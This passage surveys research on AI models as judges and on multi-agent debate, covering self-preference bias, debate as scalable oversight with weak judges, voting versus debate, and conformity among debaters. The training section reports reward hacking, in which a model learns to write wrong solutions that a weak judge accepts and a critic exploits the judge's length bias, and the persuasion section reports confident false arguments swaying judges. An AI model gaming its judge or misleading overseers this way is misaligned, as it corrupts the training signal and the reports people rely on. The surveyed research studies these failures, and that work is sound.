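Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers, but they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to settle it. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models do favour their own outputs. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that often picks its own answers may be picking the better ones. Researchers have since tried several ways to separate bias from real differences in quality.

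- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted reference judgments of the same answers. Any surplus over the reference counts as bias.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses hard questions, where a judge may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. It measures how much more often a judge favours its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability.
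- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank that a panel of outside judges gives the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did, even after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and for how generously each judge scored.

The usual remedy is to hide the models' names. In the medical study, however, showing the names weakened the preference by about 8%, so the judges must have been responding mainly to the answers themselves, and hiding the names leaves almost all of the bias in place. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it either. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels identifying whose answer is whose can themselves bias a verdict in either direction.

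A more promising remedy is a judge unrelated to any of the models it judges. A different model from the same developer may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines panels whose members never score their own answers but may score those of related models, and it cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

If two equally good models answer and one of them also acts as judge, always picking its own answer gives a *q* of exactly 0.5, so the workflow gains nothing from the other model. The same conflict of interest arises when the author model rules on objections to its own work, as could happen in the workflow by Zhou and colleagues.

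### Whether argument helps a weaker judge

The original debate proposal depends on a weaker judge reaching better verdicts after reading arguments from stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created the difference in strength by hiding information. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge chose between the answers without reading the story. Debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The debates ran for three rounds, with 150 words per argument, and the model judges saw each debate in both orders.

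Researchers have compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| Judge | Question and answers only | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more persuasiveness than its opponent. Making the consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. A false claim is easier to expose when an opponent can quote the passage that contradicts it.

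This design does not show how much of the benefit came from the argument and how much from the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine kinds of task, with 128 questions for each. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and most of the judges were weaker models.

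Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat a judge answering alone on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, but on other tasks it had little or no advantage. Even on the hidden-article tasks, judges did better when they were allowed to read the article themselves. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant could choose its own side, judges believed it as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They were better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent argued against it.

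A plausible explanation for the difference between the two groups of tasks is that the judge lacks information in one and skill in the other. Missing information only has to be supplied. If the question is who stole the ship's fuel, a verified quotation that names the thief settles the matter for any competent reader. A judge that lacks skill already has all the information, but if it can't follow a proof, it may be unable to tell a sound objection from a spurious one, because that takes the same skill. Argument can still help if it reduces a hard question to an easy check, such as one specific input on which a program gives the wrong output. In the debate about counting primes, the judge only had to check a single number.

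*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the judge could see the whole task. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The score is the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, in percentage points.

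| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 (not significant) |

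In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Because both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

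The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic. A workflow that only needs correct answers could therefore use the critic's verdict directly and skip the judge.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The successful judges reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Rebuttals may matter more when they contain information the judge can't otherwise see. In the order service, the author model explained in its reply where the card numbers went, and the judge could not have dismissed the finding without that fact.

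### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

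| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

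The paper's title overstates these results. Most of the model judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had little to correct. The people in the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and about 10 points below those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The researchers also instructed model judges to hold true or false beliefs about the topics, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models did not change significantly. Following an instruction to believe something is not the same as believing it, but these results suggest that starting accuracy explains part of the difference between people and models.

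Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that voted separately after a debate were right 53.8% of the time. When the copies had to agree on a verdict, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Raising the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference. When people voted, they were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. A workflow with several judges should therefore collect their verdicts before they read each other's.

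### Training against a judge

Judging is harder when the verdicts are used to train the model being judged, because training rewards any answer the judge accepts, whether or not it is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts that were "correct". Without a critic, training improved the solutions at first, but later the rewards kept rising while fewer solutions were correct, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

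The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge ruled against the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a model as judge instead of a program. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

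The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long critiques. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults. A length bias that causes a few wrong verdicts in an ordinary workflow can ruin one in which training rewards a model for exploiting it.

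### When only the false side is persuasive

Agarwal and Khanna (2025) report the opposite of Khan and colleagues' result in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. One model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. Another had to defend a false answer forcefully, without admitting any doubt. For example, sharks can get cancer, but the persuasive model replied that they absolutely cannot, because of their unique immune system. A judge read both answers in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

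The researchers tested five small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each playing all three roles. The judge chose false answers stated confidently over true ones stated calmly, and was often highly confident in the wrong choice. Its confidence usually fell when it was wrong, but Phi-4 stayed fairly confident even then, so a workflow can't rely on a judge's stated confidence to identify its mistakes. Confident misjudgments were least common when each side had about 90 to 120 words.

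The two findings are compatible. Khan and colleagues' debaters both tried to persuade, could answer each other, and could support their claims with quotations the judge knew were real. In Agarwal and Khanna's study, only the false side tried to persuade, neither side could reply, and the judge had nothing to check. They also did not test a calm version of the false answer, so some of the errors may come from the judge sharing the misconception rather than from the confident style.

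A workflow can easily recreate this imbalance if its prompts tell the critic to attack relentlessly and the author model to reply politely and concisely. The judge then receives a forceful objection and a mild rebuttal. Later work on persuasive agents suggests a similar risk, since models trained to win debates can learn to influence a judge with spurious criticism.

### Judges that can check a claim

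A judge that only reads has to infer the truth from text that the debaters fully control, including its length, tone and apparent confidence. If the judge runs a program itself, the output is evidence that the debaters can't adjust.

Suppose a test settles half of the cases in which exactly one of two models is right, and the judge picks the right answer in 60% of the rest. Then *q* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which raises the final accuracy in the earlier example from 72% to 76%. A test can also show that both answers are wrong, which a judge that only chooses between them cannot report. The workflow can then request a new answer, so accuracy is no longer limited to 80%.

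Running a program helps an unskilled judge because the judge no longer has to predict what the program will do. The judge still has to choose the right test. A debater may supply a test that its own answer passes for reasons unrelated to the dispute, so the judge should preferably write the test itself.

Opening a source helps a judge that lacks information. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges were right 75.6% of the time after reading a debate with verified quotations, and 92.5% of the time when they could read the story. The quotation tool confirmed that the quoted words were in the story, but not that they supported the debater's claim or that the next paragraph didn't contradict it. In the order service, the author model could accurately quote the requirement that permits short outages. A judge that saw only that quotation might dismiss the finding about the nightly backup,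 even though the full requirements support the finding.

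## Whether arguing adds anything to asking several models

A debate among three models can beat a single model for two reasons. The models may correct each other, or three answers may be more reliable than one. A majority vote benefits only from having three answers, so comparing debate with a vote shows what the discussion adds.

### What a vote gains and what shared errors take away

In the earlier voting example, three models were each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always err on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

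Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three share an outcome, right or wrong, on 60% of questions and are independent on the rest. The majority is then right 73.4% of the time (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.784). Adding voters helps only a little. Nine models with the same overlap reach 78.0%, slightly less than three independent ones, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 82%.

A vote can also reduce accuracy, because it favours whichever answer the models give most often. If each of three models is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and they answer independently, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore removes careless slips, which differ from one answer to the next, but reinforces a misconception that most of the models hold.

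Argument could help with these misconceptions. If two of three models agree on a wrong answer, a vote selects that answer even when the third model is right. In a debate, the third model can still change the result if it gives a reason that convinces the others.

### Debate against stronger baselines

Du et al. and Liang et al. reported in 2023 that debate made models more accurate, and many variants followed. Other researchers then compared these methods with stronger baselines.

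*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did not reliably beat *self-consistency*, a majority vote over several chains of reasoning from one model. It also found debate unusually sensitive to its settings. Several systems improved after tuning, including Liang and colleagues' method, and adjusting how readily the debaters agreed let debate surpass every other method in the study. Repeating this tuning requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

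Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025; *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*) tested five debate methods on nine question sets with four models. They generally allowed each debate six model calls. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly on four of the sets.

| Method | General knowledge | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
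|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| Step-by-step answer | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | not tested |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 75.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 63.0 |

With this model, the debate methods beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, so the early gains were real. But telling one model to think step by step raised its general-knowledge score by 15 points, more than either debate method did. Each debate method significantly beat a step-by-step answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of four models and nine sets. Many of the other combinations were ties, and with only three runs of each, small gains could have gone undetected.

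Debate did better in mathematics. The paper states that Du and colleagues' method scored below a step-by-step answer on all nine sets with GPT-4o mini, but the paper's table shows the method ahead on both mathematics sets and level on a third. Voting scored highest on five of the seven sets where the researchers used it. Two debate methods beat it on competition mathematics, and another beat it on a set of exam questions.

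*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the gains from voting and debate. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the researchers compared a vote on these first answers with a vote after the copies had debated. The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets, each with 100 to 300 questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
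| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher on average than the two-round debate, using five calls per question instead of fifteen. With Qwen, the lead came from two sets of calculation problems. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other five sets, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still led on those five sets, by 1.4 points. In a similar test with three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate scored within about 1.5 points of each other.

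Du and colleagues had found that debate did better than a vote, and Choi and colleagues identify a likely reason. The program that extracts each final answer from the model's text can miss a correct answer and mark it wrong. With the earlier extraction method, Qwen scored 75.3% on school mathematics after debate and 67.0% with a vote. When told to write its final answer in a fixed format, it scored 88.7% after debate and 94.0% with a vote. An apparent gain from debate may therefore reflect only better formatting.

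*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) tested 23 small models. It compared a three-round debate among three models with nine independent answers from one model, so both methods used nine calls. Debate beat a single answer but not a vote among the nine. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

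These cancellations suggest using debate only on questions where it will help. *Statistical Scouting* found that three independent votes could identify cases where debate would be harmless, but not cases where it would help. A split vote means at least one model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether debate would correct the error.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each debater holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Reading an answer adds one to that answer's weight. A round with three copies of one model works as follows:

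1. Each copy starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.7.
2. All three copies answer, and each reads all three answers, including its own.
3. On average, 2.1 of the three answers are right. The right answer's weight therefore rises from 7 to an average of 9.1, while the total weight rises from 10 to 13.
4. The new probability of answering correctly is on average 9.1/13, which is again 0.7.

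The probability does change within any one debate, rising to 77% if all three copies are right and falling to 62% if only one is. These changes balance out, so the average stays at 70% after any number of rounds. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Under these assumptions, discussion doesn't make a typical debater more accurate, and any gain over a single answer comes from the vote.

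The vote may even become slightly less accurate. In this example, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time before the debate and 78.0% of the time after one round. The copies have all read the same three answers, so their probabilities of being right now rise and fall together, and they are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

The measurements fit the theory less well than the paper claims. Choi and colleagues describe the debaters' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds on formal logic. Their curves begin at round 1, where Qwen averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for its separate answers. If round 1 means the answers after the first exchange, as seems likely from this gap, the curves leave out the largest change. The experiments support the practical conclusion that debate added little to a vote, but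 not the claim that it left the debaters' average accuracy unchanged.

### What could make arguing worthwhile

The proof assumes that a debater counts another model's answer as one more vote and takes nothing from the reasons. It also assumes either that the debaters are alike and all read each other, or that they are in certain special arrangements, such as separate groups of identical models. Choi and colleagues extend the result to the average belief of different models, provided that every model reads all the others and all start with the same total weight. The equal-weight condition excludes groups in which the better-informed models are also harder to sway.

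The assumption about reasons fails when a critic has run a test or opened a file that the others haven't seen, because its message then contains more than a vote. It also fails when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model may fail to find two factors of 8,051, but once another model proposes 83 × 97, it only has to multiply them. A wrong proposal would fail the same check, so the debaters move towards right answers more readily than towards wrong ones.

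Whether such checks improve the average depends on how often they fail, because strong debaters, like strong models that review their own work, start with more right answers than wrong ones. If debaters start out right on 70% of questions, then to raise accuracy, discussion must correct wrong answers at more than about 2.3 times the rate at which it turns right answers wrong. If they start out right on 90%, that ratio must exceed nine.

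To estimate how much debate could gain if it never lost a right answer, Choi and colleagues used the known answers to stop any debater that got a question right from changing its answer. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy to about 82%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Part of that increase comes from locking in lucky guesses. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Choi and colleagues also tested two methods that don't need the known answers, telling debaters to keep any answer that matched the majority or making them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These debates averaged about 76%, better than ordinary debate but no better than the plain vote.

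Other theories are more favourable to debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues modelled debate as inference about a concept underlying the question and proved conditions under which it beats the initial majority. The two proofs start from different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. The value of debate in a workflow depends on whether its critics supply information or checks that counting answers would miss.

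Whether debate helps may also depend on the debaters' incentives. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) finds that cooperative debate consistently does better than adversarial debate. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that debaters write misleading messages when they must win and drop useful objections when they must agree. Their alternative asks debaters to contribute truthful information towards a shared goal. It detected errors better than earlier forms of debate, though that comparison alone does not show that it is better than voting.

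These comparisons also can't settle the question for designs, where a program can't count matching answers. Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles, and the scores barely changed between rounds. But the scores measured word overlap with a reference summary, so they probably wouldn't reflect the correction of a serious factual error.

### When a task needs several agents

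Most of these experiments used questions that a model can answer in one reply. An *agent* works in steps, taking an action, such as a web search, and using the result to decide what to do next. Several agents can divide up the work as well as check each other.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four structures:

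- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs.
- Peers exchange findings over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- A coordinator assigns work to agents and checks what they return.
- A hybrid has a coordinator but also lets the agents talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Debating peers | Coordinator |
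|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

The task made far more difference than the choice between peers and a coordinator. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third examined operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. With a coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The agents also spent effort on messaging each other that they needed for the task.

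Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix, but the threshold is only a rough guide. In the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and debating peers still improved on it. On a sixth task, work in a computer terminal, a single agent scored 34.4%, and adding a coordinator lowered this to 27.8%. In the terminal and software tasks, each combination was also tested on only 20 problems.

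The researchers say they matched the structures for total reasoning tokens. But the single agent had nearly the same success rate as the debating peers and about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. This suggests that the peers used more tokens, so the comparison may favor the peers.

### How errors spread between agents

Kim and colleagues used tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They report this as error multiplication, which was 17.2 times among independent agents, 7.8 times among debating peers, 5.1 times in the hybrid and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are not counts of wrong results. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%. In the researchers' statistical model, error multiplication did not by itself significantly predict success.

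Their breakdown by type of error is more useful. Independent agents left out a necessary fact or earlier result in 24.1% of cases, debating peers in 11.2% and agents with a coordinator in 8.3%. Contradictions followed the same order, at 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. This supports comparing the agents' work before using it. But more communication also created more chances for misunderstanding. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid.

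The independent agents' results are not evidence against voting, because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A wrong output therefore stayed in the result even when the others contradicted it.

### One model playing every part

A workflow may benefit from splitting a task into steps even if separate agents add nothing. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this by having one model carry out a whole workflow in a single conversation. The model receives each role's instructions in turn, for example to write a program and then to review it.

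The researchers used a search program to design workflows for six sets of questions, then ran each workflow with GPT-4o mini, both as separate calls and as one conversation. Their method, OneFlow, produced short workflows that averaged 79.0% with separate calls and 79.4% in one conversation. An earlier method, AFlow, produced longer workflows that averaged 78.9% with separate calls and 77.7% in one conversation. The researchers estimated that the single conversation was cheaper in nearly every case, because a model can reuse its stored computation for text it has already read. They calculated these savings for an ideal case because they had no access to GPT-4o mini's internal storage.

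A model given the same instructions and the same preceding text produces the same distribution of replies, whether a developer calls it one agent or five. Giving copies of a model different job titles therefore changes their replies only by changing their instructions.

The proof assumes that each role sees the whole history. In a single conversation, the critic has just read the author model's reasoning, which a separate subagent would not have done, and may repeat its mistakes. This might explain some of AFlow's losses. They were largest on questions that require combining facts from several documents, where its score fell from 72.1 to 68.4.

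If copies of the same model add little, the case for using a group has to be that it combines different models, which a single conversation can't do. That case depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

### Measuring shared errors

How often two models agree doesn't show whether they share errors, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions.

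*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and measures how often they picked the same wrong option. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A higher rate suggests a shared tendency. The study found substantially more matching among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found more matching among accurate models, including those from different developers.

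That last finding means that using models from different developers does not guarantee different mistakes. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more alike. Some of this similarity may come from the questions. The paper notes that one wrong option may be closer to the truth than the others, so better models tend to choose it. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also appear to share an error when they all give the right answer.

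*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also corrects for accuracy, but includes agreement on right answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option. The probabilities help when two models choose different options although both were almost evenly divided between them, which a count of final answers would treat as a clear disagreement. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so the simpler measure applies more widely.

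Neither measure directly shows how often the critic misses the author model's faults, which is what matters in a review workflow. Suppose both models judge 80% of the points in a set of designs correctly. If their errors are independent, the critic will recognise about 80 of every 100 faults the author model makes. If the critic shares the misconception behind 60 of those faults, it can recognise at most 40, although its overall accuracy is still 80%. A team can estimate the miss rate by testing candidate critics on the author model's known mistakes. The test should also include sound work, or it will favour a critic that objects to everything.

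### Mixed groups against copies

Replacing copies with different models improves a vote only if the new models are accurate enough. In the earlier example, three copies that were each right 70% of the time and shared 60% of their outcomes produced a majority vote that was right 73.4% of the time. If two independent models that are each right 60% of the time replace two of the copies, the majority is right only 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the remaining 70% model alone. The replacements would each have to be right about 64% of the time to match the three copies.

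Tests of mixed groups are consistent with this tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues had each debater draw its reply from a randomly chosen model instead of always using the same one, and report gains for every debate method they tried. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. A majority vote can't make these corrections, and they outnumbered the cases where discussion turned a right answer wrong. The paper still found that voting over independent answers used the same compute at least as efficiently.

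Two other tests found little benefit. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 points below teams using only their stronger model. Mixed teams of debating peers scored 2.0 points higher, a gain the researchers attribute largely to the stronger model.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a pilot that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On three of six question sets, the mixed workflow scored 2.0 to 5.1 points below the best workflow using only one of them. On the other three, it tied or led by at most 0.4 points. Only one search method designed the mixed workflow, and a better division of work between the models might have scored higher.

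A fair test should compare a mixed group with both its strongest member and the average of its members, because adding a strong model to a group of weak ones will usually raise the score even if the weak ones contribute nothing. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a method for debate between different models, reports 54.04% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53% for a simple vote of independent agents. These percentages match 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, so the difference is probably three questions.

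A critic, unlike a voter, doesn't need to be as accurate as the author model. It can be worse at writing designs and still notice that a retry will charge a customer twice, and the author model or a test can then confirm the fault. The voting results therefore don't rule out the advantage that Kanamarlapudi and K measured for a cross-family critic of software designs. They do suggest choosing that critic for the faults it catches, since a model from another developer may be weaker overall and still share the author model's misconceptions.

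## Whether debating models give way to each other

Debate adds little to a vote partly because the models share mistakes. Conformity may be another reason, since a model with the right answer may drop it when the majority disagrees, before it can persuade the others.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies of plain peer debate, the kind that Du and colleagues used. One also tests debates with a judge, but none gives a model the job of critic.

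### Comparing a group with a model on its own

A debater may change its answer after reading the others for reasons other than conformity. Models give different answers to the same question from one call to the next. Asking a model to reconsider can make it change a right answer even when no other model is involved, as Huang and colleagues found with self-refinement. Another debater may also have given a good reason to change. Even without reasons, a different answer from four equally able models is some evidence of a mistake.

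An experiment can account for the first two explanations by asking the same model to reconsider alone, with the same prompt but no other answers to read. Comparing the group with a single answer isn't enough, because a single answer shows how accurate a model is but not how readily it changes its answers when asked to reconsider.

Suppose a model abandons 10% of its right answers when it reconsiders alone. If it also abandons 10% in a group, the group *mirrors* the model's own instability. The group *amplifies* that instability if the model abandons 25%, and *dampens* it if the model abandons 4%. The same comparison works for other rates, such as the share of wrong answers the model corrects. A group can amplify both rates, so that the model abandons more right answers and corrects more wrong ones than it does alone.

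### How often disagreements end badly

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, sort the state of a debate after each round into four types:

- positive agreement (PA), when every model gives the right answer
- negative agreement (NA), when every model gives the same wrong answer
- positive disagreement (PD), when the models differ and at least one is right
- negative disagreement (ND), when the models differ and all are wrong

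Their *disagreement collapse rate* covers the questions that start in positive disagreement and gives the share that do not end in positive agreement:

collapse rate = (questions that go from PD at the start to NA, ND or PD at the end) / (questions in PD at the start)

A second formula measures how often models abandon a right answer from one round to the next:

abandonment rate = (questions that go from PD in one round to NA or ND in the next) / (questions in PD in the first of those rounds)

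Suppose two models debate 100 questions, and on 20 of them one model starts out right and the other wrong. After one round, both are right on 8 of the 20, both give the same wrong answer on 7, they give different wrong answers on 1, and they remain split on 4. The collapse rate is (7 + 1 + 4)/20, or 60%, and the abandonment rate is (7 + 1)/20, or 40%. The four remaining splits count as collapses even though the model that started out right may have kept its answer.

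Yao and colleagues present the abandonment rate as a measure of an individual model, but the formula counts only questions on which every model ends up wrong. In a group of three, one model could drop the right answer while another keeps it, and the formula as printed would not count this case.

The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in groups of two or three. They answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the validation questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Each debate ran for five rounds. In the version with a judge, Qwen3-32B read the debate and had to pick one of the debaters' answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the collapse rate in brackets. The "one model" columns give the score of the better debater answering alone.

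| Debaters | MMLU-Pro, one model | Debate | Debate with judge | CommonsenseQA, one model | Debate | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 (63) | 71.1 (46) | 85.5 | 83.6 (82) | 86.7 (41) |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 (62) | 65.6 (37) | 85.0 | 83.7 (86) | 85.3 (41) |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 (55) | 72.3 (42) | 85.5 | 81.0 (80) | 86.5 (36) |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 (32) | 72.8 (36) | 85.5 | 85.6 (43) | 86.1 (50) |
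| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 (37) | 66.3 (31) | 85.0 | 84.5 (49) | 85.4 (39) |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 (27) | 74.2 (37) | 85.5 | 85.9 (43) | 86.7 (59) |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 (33) | 72.3 (51) | 85.5 | 84.9 (52) | 86.4 (50) |

Without a judge, debates between two models scored below a single model in five of six cases. When exactly one of the two models started out right, the debate failed to settle on the right answer (a "collapse") 55% to 86% of the time. Choosing one of the two answers at random would fail 50% of the time, but the debates did worse partly because unresolved splits count as collapses. On MMLU-Pro, collapses made up about 10% of all questions, since they can only occur when exactly one model starts out right.

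According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy makes debating models less accurate than a single model. The table supports this for most two-model debates without a judge. But three-model debates without a judge beat the single model in six of eight cases, and debates with a judge beat it in all 14.

A simpler explanation for the judge's benefit in the Llama debates is that Qwen was the better model on both sets of questions. All four Llama-only debates with a Qwen judge scored below Qwen answering alone. In the Qwen debates, the judge was no stronger than the debaters, yet with two debaters it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 66.6% to 71.1% by picking the right side more often than chance.

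When two Qwen models and a Llama model debated CommonsenseQA questions, adding a judge raised both accuracy and the collapse rate. But collapse rates with and without a judge are hard to compare because they probably cover different sets of questions. Yao and colleagues describe the judge's rate as how often it sides with a wrong answer during a disagreement, which may leave out debates that had already settled.

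These results can't show whether debate amplifies anything, because no model reconsidered its answer without debating. A single answer is also a weak baseline for a debate that uses at least ten model calls.

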